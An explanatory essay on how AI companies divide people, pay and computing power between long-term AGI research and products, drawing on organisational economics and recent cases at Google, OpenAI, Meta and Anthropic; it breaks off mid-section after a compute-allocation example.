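# General AI research and narrow AI products in one company: where they conflict and how firms coordinate them

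## What the two kinds of work are, and why one company does both

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, or better. Several companies, including Google and OpenAI (the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT), are trying to build it while also selling AI products. Research toward AGI may take many years and may lead nowhere, while a product has to improve every few months because its users can switch to a rival's. But both kinds of work need the same scarce chips and many of the same people, and each helps the other. Companies have tried several ways to combine them, from isolated laboratories to a single model that serves every purpose, and have often changed their approach.

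### AGI research and narrow products

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. People now often use it as shorthand for any very capable AI, and firms define it in different ways.

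Burnell and his co-authors at Google DeepMind propose to measure progress toward AGI by testing a system on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and learning. A sample of adults would do the same tasks, and the resulting profile would show where the system beats most people and where it falls short. Several of the ten, including learning and attention, still lack good tests. This is awkward for a company, because a team working toward AGI has no number comparable to the users and revenue a product team can report every quarter.

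Much AGI research is long-horizon, meaning its payoff is uncertain and years away. Continual learning is an example. A language model normally learns during training and then stays fixed while people use it. Researchers in this area want a model that keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned before.

A narrow product is an AI system that a company builds, tunes or sells for a limited use. One example is Facebook's face-tagging tool of the late 2010s, which found the faces in a photo, estimated how likely each was to belong to one of the user's friends, and suggested whom to tag.

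A product can be narrow even if the model inside it ranks high on any scale of general ability. ChatGPT, for example, is a chat app, but its model can do much more than chat. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues in which narrow systems perform clearly scoped tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure, and general systems can also do things like learn new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that two categories are too few and proposed five levels, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

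### Training, serving and fine-tuning

To train a model, a computer works through examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model for users. *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook*, by Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, reports that at Facebook in 2018, training a model typically took hours or days, while serving could involve tens of trillions of runs a day for one product, generally in real time.

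Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training that fits an existing model to a particular job. It needs far less data than training a new model, and *Foundation models in brief* (2022) explains that a limited set of labelled examples can be enough. Often a developer can leave the model unchanged and instead write a prompt, which describes the task in ordinary language and may include a few worked examples.

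All of this uses compute, the chips and running time needed to train, test and serve models. Training takes large blocks of compute before anyone has paid for the result, while the compute needed for serving grows with each additional user.

### Why one company does both

OpenAI, an organisation devoted to AGI, began selling access to its models in June 2020. It said that sales would help pay for its research (OpenAI, 2020). It also expected to learn from the problems that arose when people used its systems in the real world, not all of which it could predict in a laboratory.

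The financial argument for doing both has grown stronger as spending has risen. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, up from $30 billion in earlier years. In an interview reported in PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI*, Alphabet's chief executive described the spending as a response to demand the company could already see, and said supply was the constraint. Spending on that scale is easier to defend to shareholders when customers are waiting for the capacity, and researchers can use some of the same machines.

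Users provide data as well as money. Facebook trained its advertising models on people's earlier interactions with ads, so use of the product generated data for improving it. Chatbot users can also provide useful data when they rate an answer or abandon a task halfway.

Research also helps products. In 2019 Google's search engine began using BERT, a new kind of language model that came directly out of the company's research on language. Google described the change in *Understanding searches better than ever before* as the biggest leap forward in Search in five years. Publishing research papers is also one way AI companies recruit scientists who could work elsewhere.

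Separate companies could do the two kinds of work, with a research laboratory licensing its models to product companies. But a firm that does both keeps the revenue and the feedback, and does not depend on a supplier that may become a competitor.

### From separate systems to shared models

In the 2010s a product usually had its own AI system, which engineers built from research ideas. At Facebook, even a single service could use many models. Its translation service covered more than 2,000 directions, such as English to Spanish, and each had its own model. Another system, whose tasks included detecting spam and suspicious payments, ran hundreds of distinct models every day. The methods varied from service to service, and some were not neural networks.

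Research and products also ran on different software. Hazelwood and colleagues describe how Facebook's researchers worked in PyTorch, a flexible set of tools for experiments, while products ran on Caffe2, which engineers had tuned for speed. A researcher might accept a program that ran 30 percent slower if it was easier to inspect, but that slowdown would be too much for a service with two billion users. When a research project produced something valuable, engineers traditionally rewrote its training process for the product. The hardware also differed in part, since Facebook trained models on both ordinary processors and graphics chips (GPUs) but served its major products mainly on ordinary processors.

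Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, changed this. OpenAI contrasted its 2020 service with AI systems "designed for one use-case". A customer typed in any text and the model continued it, and the same model could translate, summarise or answer questions depending on the prompt. Researchers soon called such systems foundation models, meaning models that a developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks.

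Foundation models are so expensive to make that their owners must use them many times to recover the cost, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out. A company that has paid for one therefore also has a strong financial reason to build as many products on it as it can.

Google now puts its new general models into its own products. In November 2025, Gemini 3 became the first Gemini model to go into Search on the day of its release, TechInformed reported. In October 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It also put the model into the Gemini chat app and AI Mode, the conversational part of Search (Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*).

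The change is incomplete. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page still lists specialised models for video, music, interactive worlds and robots. Google also makes smaller Flash models, which answer much faster than the larger ones and, according to Pichai, have 90 percent of their capability. "One model" therefore often means a family of related models, with the cheaper ones doing the high-volume work.

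When a company's products share a model, a fault in that model can appear in everything built on it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised this danger early. When each product had its own model, a bad translation model affected translations but not the advertising system.

The words "research" and "product" now often describe different uses of one model and one stock of chips. At Facebook in 2018, research and products had separate models, each with its own code. Some versions of BERT strained traditional hardware, so Google used the latest generation of its specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to serve search results. Chips of that kind also train models, so researchers cannot use a chip for experiments while it is answering customers' questions.

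### What the two compete for

Compute is the most visible of the four things the two kinds of work compete for. PPC Land reports that Pichai spends an hour every week reviewing how much compute each project and team at Google uses. At OpenAI, researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project.

People are scarce in a different way because they can leave, some to release products and others to do research. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 because the company would not release their chatbot. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on its models' reasoning, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he considered hard to do there. More product work would have kept De Freitas and Shazeer, but probably not Tworek.

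Leaders' attention is harder to measure. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became Alphabet's chief scientist. According to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), he said stepping back would let him focus on the broader development of AGI, which suggests that one person could not easily do both jobs. There may have been other reasons, since Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that the change followed model delays and several prominent departures.

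The last is time. A former OpenAI employee described companies that want the best model every quarter, but a project such as continual learning may have no results to show for many quarters. Extra chips do not fully solve this, because a team that keeps stopping to help with launches loses track of its own work.

### Two opposite failures

If a company handles this competition badly, its research may never reach users, or its products may crowd out the research that later products would need.

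The usual example of the first failure is the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models and the "T" in ChatGPT. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) while working at Google. Many of the best earlier translation systems processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer relates all the words to one another at once, through a mechanism called attention, so many calculations can run in parallel and training takes less time. On a standard English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, which was more than two points above the best earlier result. It also set a single-model record for English to French after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs.

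Google published the design, and anyone could build on it. Inside the company, De Freitas had started a chatbot called Meena. Shazeer later joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. The two men asked Google to open it to outside researchers, build it into the company's voice assistant and offer a public demonstration. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that executives refused several times, at least once saying that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February.

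People still disagree about why Google held back. Current and former employees told Fox Business that executives feared harm to the company's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023) emphasizes Google's size. Google had about 7,000 people working on AI, compared with about 150 AI researchers at OpenAI, and former staff recalled that several layers of management had to approve an idea. ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who later ran Microsoft's AI business, has also described the frustration at Google over LaMDA.

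Pichai rejects much of this story. He says Google's researchers developed the transformer to solve product problems such as translation, and that it went into Search through BERT. He remembers the internal version of LaMDA as much too toxic for a product, and says Google held it to a higher standard. The evidence partly supports him. By October 2019, BERT was helping Google interpret one in ten English-language searches in the United States, so the research had reached very many people three years before ChatGPT. Caution also had merit. Microsoft had to restrict its own new chatbot in February 2023, soon after launch, when users reported false and sometimes unhinged answers.

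Google used the transformer where it improved an existing service and the company already knew how to measure the improvement. Google held back where using it meant launching an unfamiliar product that might embarrass the company or draw people away from Search. This failure was narrower than the popular account, in which the research went unused, but it was still serious because a much smaller company reached the mass market first.

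OpenAI has since been accused of the opposite failure. In early 2026, ten current and former employees said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* that the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People close to the company said that researchers outside language models were often refused computing credits, or received too few to test their ideas. Tworek had wanted to work on continual learning, and people close to him said that the leadership turned down his requests for more staff and compute.

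Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the description. He said long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that went beyond any single product. People familiar with the Tworek dispute said the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing language-model design more promising. If so, Tworek may have lost a disagreement about research direction, which also happens in laboratories that have no products to sell.

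Chen and the employees could all be right. He did not break the majority down, and research is hard to separate from product work when both use the same models. A company can reasonably count training its next language model as research, even though the same model will end up in ChatGPT. Someone with a different idea of how machines should learn could still be short of credits.

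## How researchers are rewarded when product results are easier to measure

When a product team and a long-term research team ask for the same chips, the product team usually has better evidence for its request, so even a leader who wants both to succeed can keep choosing the product. Economists and organisation theorists studied this problem in other industries long before AI companies faced it, and many of their findings concern measurement.

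### Why exploration loses by default

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished two uses of an organisation's resources. Exploration is the search for new possibilities, including experiment, play and risk-taking. Exploitation is refining and using what already works. An organisation that only explores ends up with many undeveloped ideas and no particular skill, while one that only exploits can become very good at something second-rate and keep doing it.

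March argues that exploitation has a built-in advantage because the returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often go to a different part of the organisation. Engineers who make a chatbot answer faster can see within days whether people use it more. It may take years to show that a new way of training models works, and the benefit may then go to a product team that did none of the work. A company that simply learns from its results will therefore get many more clear lessons about exploitation than about exploration.

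The advantage also grows, because each success makes an organisation better at an activity and further success more likely, while the alternative gets no practice. March points out that an organisation can become so good at an inferior activity that it neglects a superior one. This could happen at an AI company without anyone being greedy or short-sighted. A laboratory that has refined one model design for years will probably get more from another month on it than from a first month on a rival design, even if the rival would eventually prove better. Whichever side was right about the science, OpenAI's language models had that advantage over the research Tworek wanted to do.

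March also built a computer simulation of how an organisation and its members learn from each other. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 features of the world, and the organisation has an official belief about each. People gradually adopt the official beliefs, which in turn shift toward those of the people who know more than the organisation. The organisation ended up knowing most when it learned quickly from its members and they conformed slowly. Members who conformed quickly gained at first, because the official beliefs were better than the average person's, but the organisation soon had no dissenters left to learn from.

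The simulation may overstate the damage in a laboratory because it leaves out experiments, which sometimes let a dissenter settle an argument. It still gives a company that hires unusual researchers a reason not to convert them quickly to its usual approach.

### When one employee has both tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, found a related problem in the pay of a single employee. When someone has several duties, pay affects which of them get attention as well as how hard the person works. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to shift time from creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not cover, to the basic skills that are tested.

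A simplified version of their model applies this to research. An employee splits effort between a product task, t₁, and a research task, t₂. The firm cannot see effort directly and has only a rough signal of each:

x₁ = t₁ + noise

x₂ = t₂ + noise

The noise stands for luck and measurement error. It averages zero, and its variance, a measure of how widely it scatters, is v₁ for the product task and v₂ for research. A month's user numbers reveal more about a product team's work than a month's results reveal about a long research project, so v₂ is larger. The employee receives

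pay = s + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where s is a fixed salary and b₁ and b₂ are the rewards for each unit of measured result. Effort costs the employee (t₁ + t₂)²/2. Each additional hour is therefore more tiring than the last, but an hour of research is exactly as tiring as an hour of product work.

Suppose the firm pays 0.5 for product results and 0.3 for research results. An hour of product work takes the same effort as an hour of research but earns more, so the employee spends every hour on product work. The same happens if the rates are 0.5 and 0.49. To get any research from someone who also has product duties, the firm must set both rates to the same value, b. The employee then has no preference about how to split the time and can follow the manager's instructions. The employee increases total effort until the added burden of one more unit equals the pay for it, which happens when t₁ + t₂ = b.

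The firm still has to choose b. A higher rate produces more effort but makes pay depend more on luck. A risk-averse employee wants extra pay for bearing that risk. If the errors in the two signals are independent, the cost of the risk is (r/2)b²(v₁ + v₂), where r measures the employee's dislike of it. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the firm in either task, the combined gain to the firm and the employee is

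b − b²/2 − (r/2)b²(v₁ + v₂)

The terms are the value of the work, the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk. The gain is largest where its slope is zero, or 1 − b − rb(v₁ + v₂) = 0, which gives

b = 1 / (1 + r(v₁ + v₂))

How accurately the firm can measure research affects how strongly it should reward both research and product work. Even if the firm could measure product work perfectly, it would have to keep the reward for product work weak, because a strong one would draw the employee away from research.

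Suppose r = 1, v₁ = 0.25 and v₂ = 4. An employee with only one task needs a reward for that task alone, so only that task's noise matters.

| Job | Noise that counts | Best reward rate (b) | Effort supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 4.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product only | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Research only | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Two employees with mixed jobs supply about 0.38 units of effort between them. If one does only product work and the other only research, they supply 1.00. Assuming the mixed employees divide their time evenly, separating the jobs raises product work from 0.19 to 0.80 units, but research only from 0.19 to 0.20. In this example, separate jobs help mainly because the firm can reward product work strongly. The researcher's reward stays weak, but the researcher no longer has a better-paid task to switch to.

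Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that, with two identical workers and many small tasks, it is best to give one worker all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all those that are easiest to measure. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks has weaker financial incentives and a lighter workload. They suggest that this may help explain how firms organise research and development.

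### What the model leaves out

As research becomes harder to measure, v₂ grows and the best b falls toward zero, leaving only the salary. In the simplified model, an employee paid only a salary does no work. Holmstrom and Milgrom avoid this by assuming that people enjoy working up to some limit, so a salaried employee works up to that limit and divides the time as the manager asks. They show that paying only a salary can then be best even if one of the tasks is easy to measure.

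Many researchers also care which task they do. Suppose research gives an employee satisfaction worth p per unit of effort, on top of any pay. The employee will then do both tasks when b₁ equals b₂ + p, so the firm can pay up to p more for product results without losing the research. A company whose staff joined to build AGI is partly protected in this way, but it can also lose people who would rather leave than do other work, as OpenAI lost Tworek.

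The model also leaves out ideas that pass between people. A researcher who sees where a product fails may find a good research problem, and separate jobs make that less likely. If Pichai is right that Google's researchers developed the transformer to solve problems such as translation, close contact with products was very valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a related case in which work on one task makes the other less tiring, so rewarding the task that the firm can measure may increase effort on both.

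They also acknowledge that a firm cannot always split tasks. A worker making goods can usually work faster by taking less care, and a manager cannot assign the speed to one person and the care to another. Training a large language model has some of the same difficulty, because the choices that make a model a scientific advance also affect how fast and cheaply it runs in a product.

Some evidence for the central idea comes from a distant field, the sale of electronic components. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on companies that sold these components through either their own sales staff or independent agents, who typically have stronger incentives. Difficulty in measuring what each salesperson sold was the best predictor that a company used its own staff. This fits the model but does not show that the same choice would improve research.

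### Paying for later success

The timing of a reward may matter as much as its size. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this in experiments with 379 people at Harvard Business School's computer laboratory. In the main experiment, each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, price, colour and recipe, and saw the profit after every round. In a letter, the previous manager described a good strategy for the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The most profitable site was the school, but moving there raised profit only after the participant also made large changes to at least two of the other choices.

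All the groups had the same task and differed only in their pay. One group received a fixed wage and another received half the profits from all 20 rounds. A third received half the profits from only the last ten rounds, so early failure did not reduce their pay and they could still earn from later success. Two more groups had this third contract with the added condition that the game would end after ten rounds if profits were too low. One of these two groups would receive a payout if that happened.

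| Pay scheme | Share finishing at the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, with a threat of early termination | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payout | 65% |

People who earned a share of every round's profit mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. In the first ten rounds they chose a new location about half the time, compared with 82 percent for those who earned nothing until later. The more cautious people in the profit-sharing group were less likely to find the best strategy. Participants on a fixed wage could also fail without losing pay, but they searched less carefully than those with the delayed reward. Only 55 percent kept full notes of their choices and profits, compared with 82 percent of the delayed-reward group. The difference between the fixed wage and ordinary profit-sharing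 was only weakly significant, so the experiment is better evidence for delayed rewards than for salaries.

The termination result is the most relevant to AI laboratories. A company may promise researchers time to fail but review their compute allocation every quarter. If a poor review can end the project, the promise may achieve little, because in the experiment the threat of termination removed most of the benefit of delayed reward. However, the sessions lasted only about an hour, and Ederer and Manso had made sure that a better location existed, while a team working on continual learning can't be sure that a better method exists.

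*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied real scientists over much longer periods. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, supports life scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health had shorter review cycles, goals fixed in advance and less forgiving renewals. The paper compared Hughes scientists with others of similar accomplishment and tracked how each person's output changed. It estimated that Hughes support raised the number of papers by 39 percent, and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The Hughes scientists also produced more papers that did worse than their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

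This is stronger evidence about research than the lemonade-stand experiment. But the institute chose people it expected to do well, and a statistical comparison can adjust only for recorded differences. Hughes scientists also gained prestige and money, which may explain part of the effect. The study covers individual academics with their own laboratories, whereas training a frontier model takes a large team and an enormous amount of compute, so waiting ten years for results is much more expensive than in biology.

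A company can tolerate failure without rewarding everyone equally. *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) reports a field experiment with a large life sciences company. A single prize for the best innovation produced significantly more novel work than the same total shared among the ten best. One plausible reason is that a safe, fairly good idea might win one of ten prizes but is very unlikely to win a single prize. The prize structure also affected teams much more than individuals. A company might therefore combine secure salaries with a large reward for a rare success. It would still need a way to recognise that success, which could take years for long-term research.

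### Separate units under the same leaders

Giving research and product work to different people doesn't settle how the two groups should work together. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) recommend giving exploratory work its own unit, with separate staff, processes and culture, and connecting it to the existing business through a closely integrated senior executive team. They call a company organized this way ambidextrous. The new unit can use the company's money, expertise and customers without having to work like the older business, which can continue with fewer distractions.

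O'Reilly, Tushman and their colleagues examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in 15 business units. More than 90 percent of the 15 attempts with an ambidextrous structure reached their goals, compared with about a quarter of the seven inside ordinary departments. None of the nine teams drawn from several departments succeeded, nor did any of the four independent units without support from the management hierarchy. Seven of the eight projects that switched to an ambidextrous structure improved substantially.

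The gap is very large, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The companies chose their own structures, and a company that gives a project its own unit and a senior sponsor probably also believes in it more, which alone could help it succeed. A project could also count as a success if the company had made practical use of something it learned, which leaves room for judgement. The projects that changed structure are better evidence because each is compared with its own past, although a reorganisation often also brings new leaders and money.

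At *USA Today*, one of the detailed cases, several things changed at once. The newspaper set up its website in 1995 as an independent operation on a different floor, with staff from outside. The site made a small profit but grew slowly. Newspaper executives saw it as a competitor and had little reason to help. It ran short of cash and began losing talented staff. Its head wanted a complete break from the newspaper. Instead, the publisher, Tom Curley, replaced her, brought in a head for a new television operation and removed several senior executives who disagreed with his plan. The newspaper, website and television operations stayed physically separate, but their leaders met every day to share stories.

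Curley also replaced executives' separate bonuses with a common one that depended on growth across print, web and television. These executives decided what to share, and one whose bonus depended only on the newspaper had little reason to lend its reporters to the website. It is reasonable to combine a shared measure for executives with the separate measures that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for specialists, because the executives divide resources between people who each do one kind of work.

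Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker, made a similar change to its managers' pay. It also gave its new units autonomy and a budget that the older business could not take back. In 1991 its president cancelled dozens of small research projects on conventional lenses and devoted the entire corporate research budget to six possible breakthroughs. Sales grew from about $300 million to over $1 billion over the next ten years.

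O'Reilly and Tushman found an exception for innovations that would directly replace an existing product, where ordinary departments did as well as ambidextrous structures. At an AI company, the next general model usually replaces the current one, so their results give little reason to separate the team that builds it from the teams that use it. The case for separation is stronger for research that doesn't fit into the current products, such as a very different way for machines to learn.

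Julian Birkinshaw and Cristina Gibson raise a more general objection in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization*. They warn that separation can isolate research groups, many of which have failed to get their ideas accepted because they had too few links with the core business. Google's early chatbot had a similar problem even with shared leaders, because those leaders declined to release it. Birkinshaw and Gibson prefer a culture in which people in the same unit move between exploring and exploiting as the work requires. In the multitask model, such people have mixed jobs and can receive only weak financial rewards, so the company has to rely on good judgement and their interest in the work.

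*Guest editorial*, an overview of these theories, describes another possibility, a sequential approach in which a company alternates between exploration and long periods of exploitation. This may suit a company with stable products, but AI companies release models so often that they might never have a quiet period for exploration, and researchers may not wait for one.

Some scholars doubt that an established company can adapt by any of these methods. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), organisational ecologists believe that a firm suited to one environment cannot change its basic traits when the environment changes. O'Reilly considers this too fatalistic because managers can learn. Birkinshaw and Tushman had favoured different solutions. *Organizational Ambidexterity* (Raisch, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2009), which they both co-wrote, listed basic questions that remained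 open, including whether the balance belongs in individuals or in the organisation as a whole. This research doesn't settle how an AI company should organise itself, but it gives good reason to distrust a separate laboratory with no strong advocate among the company's leaders.

### What AI companies reward

A launch is easy to reward because it has a date, a responsible team and, soon afterwards, user numbers. If a company promotes people for launches and gives only vague credit for research, it has set b₁ above b₂, and staff with both duties will tend to drift toward launches. Raising everyone's salary would not help, because the gap between the two rewards would remain. The company could instead promote researchers through a separate process, in which people who understand the work judge it and give no credit for launches.

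Benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's ability, make research easier to measure, but they cover only some of what a company wants from a model. *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025) describes a case from April 2025, when an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. This version gave unusually long answers full of emoji, and Meta confirmed that it had customised it for chat. The version that Meta released was different, and users had mixed results with the public models. Chatbot Arena had measured something real about the experimental version, but its ranking was a poor guide to the models that people could use.

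Benchmarks also favour some kinds of research over others. A team training the next frontier model can test each version as soon as it is ready, while a team looking for a new learning method may have nothing worth testing for years. Even if a company puts both teams in a research division separate from its products, the second still has to compete with work that is easier to measure. In October 2025, Meta cut 600 jobs across FAIR, its older research laboratory, and its product and infrastructure teams, while the group training its next generation of models was still hiring. Because product teams also lost jobs, the cuts did not simply favour products over research.

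Publication provides a different measure of researchers' work, because outside experts can judge a paper. Their judgement helps managers who cannot assess the work themselves. Publication also helps the researcher find another job, and it helps competitors, as Google discovered after publishing the transformer. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a firm should restrict employees' private activities most tightly when their main work is hard to measure and reward. This gives an AI company a reason besides secrecy to restrict publication, because a paper may help its writer's career more than it helps the firm.

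However, the private activity in their model brings the firm no benefit, whereas publication provides some of the missing information about research. A company that holds back papers may have to judge its researchers by internal opinion or by whether their work has reached a product. In the numerical example, if restrictions on publishing raised the research noise from 4 to 9, the best reward for a research specialist would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. A company could reduce this loss of information by delaying papers instead of banning them, or by asking outside scientists to review the work in confidence.

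Competition for staff has made pay very high for a few researchers. Buntz cites reports that in 2025 Meta offered some researchers $100 million for one year's work and others $300 million over four years. A guaranteed sum works like the fixed salary in the multitask model. It can persuade someone to join and lets them fail without losing pay, but it gives them no financial reason to choose research over product work. If the money depends on having a successful AI model within a year, it is closer to the profit-sharing that discouraged exploration in the lemonade experiment.

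The prospect of a very large offer may also change what researchers do. Recruiters can bid only for people whose achievements they know about, so a researcher at a company that publishes little has a reason to seek work on a famous model, even if a less visible project is scientifically more important.

Companies have to respond to rivals' offers. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Google improved pay while Meta was making aggressive offers, and later gave some staff large retention and equity bonuses. Several prominent researchers left Google DeepMind anyway. Employees told Nolan that some people were moving to laboratories that had not yet gone public, hoping to become very rich when they did. They also described burnout and frustration at falling behind competitors. One engineer had worked 60-hour weeks for a long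 time.

Shares can, in principle, encourage patience. Ederer and Manso suggest share grants that grow with a manager's time at the company regardless of performance, or share options that the manager can use only after a long wait. If early results are poor, the company can reset the options' price so that later success still rewards the manager. They also cite research that found more patents at firms with such long-term rewards, although this correlation does not show which caused which.

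Shares in a company about to go public may reward much shorter-term work. Investors will price the company on its revenue and growth, and an employee who can sell soon afterwards has little financial reason to care about a result five years away. A long ban on selling would give them more reason to care. But one researcher's work barely affects a large company's share price, so the shares probably influence where people work more than what they work on. If a researcher leaves one laboratory for shares in another, their old project may lose the person who understood it best.

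## Dividing computing power between research, training and customers

Pay affects which projects researchers want to work on, but nearly every AI project also needs chips. Anna Goldie, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said the company offered her more computing power to keep her from leaving to start her own, but she left anyway, according to The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said some researchers at top laboratories work on language models mainly because they would get no AI chips otherwise. A company can therefore redirect its research through the compute budget without changing anyone's job or salary.

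### How companies assign their chips

Dividing computing power starts with a forecast of customer demand. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). Its finance chief spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute. He described building the forecast from detailed demand estimates and planning for a "cone of uncertainty" (Sozai, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). Anthropic then uses the capacity to develop models, speed up its own work and serve customers.

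A company that underestimates demand for compute has to turn customers away, and one that overestimates it may not be able to pay for what it bought. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against overbuying. He has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

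In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, which suggests it had contracted for less than it needed. Its compute costs rose 77 percent from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47 percent. The faster growth in compute costs was a main reason an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million.

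Large training runs need chips reserved for them, because a frontier model takes a great many chips working together for months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Demis Hassabis said Google merged its two AI laboratories because even Google could not run two frontier projects at once (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Sundar Pichai gave a similar reason when he moved more model-building teams into the merged laboratory in April 2024, writing in *Building for our AI future* that this would put "compute-intensive model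 building in one place".

Anthropic schedules training around customers' peak hours, one person familiar with the matter told Axios. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company also spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips from its different suppliers. These measures help a company use its chips more fully, but someone still has to decide which research should get them.

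Google Brain, one of the two laboratories that Google merged in 2023, divided much of its computing power through an internal market. Each researcher received credits to buy chips at prices that rose and fell with demand. Goldie recalled that people pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Google still reserves some computing power for individual researchers, but according to Dai, the amount shrinks whenever the company is training a large model. Researchers who want more now tend to propose short-term research that might contribute to the next version of Gemini.

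OpenAI ranks its projects centrally. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen described a spreadsheet of about 300 projects that he and Jakub Pachocki review every one to two months. He said people were "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for chips. In June 2026, he said on Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that the company was by then giving large blocks of compute to three to five main bets in each research group. Managers also had flexible pools to use for ideas they believed in.

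Each method suits a different kind of research. Under a market, a researcher can pursue an idea that no executive likes, as long as a few people's credits are enough to test it. But a market is a poor way to assemble tens of thousands of chips for one run. Central ranking can do that, but leaders have to understand 300 projects well enough to compare them. OpenAI's flexible pools are a sensible compromise, although a manager whose results depend on the main bets may use the pool for those too.

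Senior executives, such as Pichai in his weekly review, make the final decision, but informal influence also matters. Google co-founder Sergey Brin no longer has an executive title, yet he has pushed resources toward areas he favours, such as AI that improves itself, according to a source cited in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026).

### What an efficient split would look like

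The standard economic rule is to divide a scarce resource so that one more unit would add the same value, called its marginal value, in every use. If one more chip would add a value of 5 in serving customers and 3 in research, the company gains 2 by moving a chip from research to serving. It should keep moving chips until the two marginal values are equal.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. It gives x units to research and y units to serving, and estimates their values as

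research: 10√x

serving: 20√y

Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The marginal values, 5/√x for research and 10/√y for serving, are equal when √y = 2√x, or y = 4x. Since x + y = 100, research gets 20 units and serving gets 80.

Now suppose a product becomes popular and the value of serving doubles to 40√y. Its marginal value becomes 20/√y, and the rule gives y = 16x. Research now gets 100/17 units, or about 5.9, which is about 70 percent less than before, even though the value of every research project is unchanged.

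| Situation | Research units | Serving units | Research value | Serving value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before demand rises | 20 | 80 | 44.7 | 178.9 | 223.6 |
| After, following the rule | 5.9 | 94.1 | 24.3 | 388.1 | 412.3 |
| After, with research held at 20 | 20 | 80 | 44.7 | 357.8 | 402.5 |

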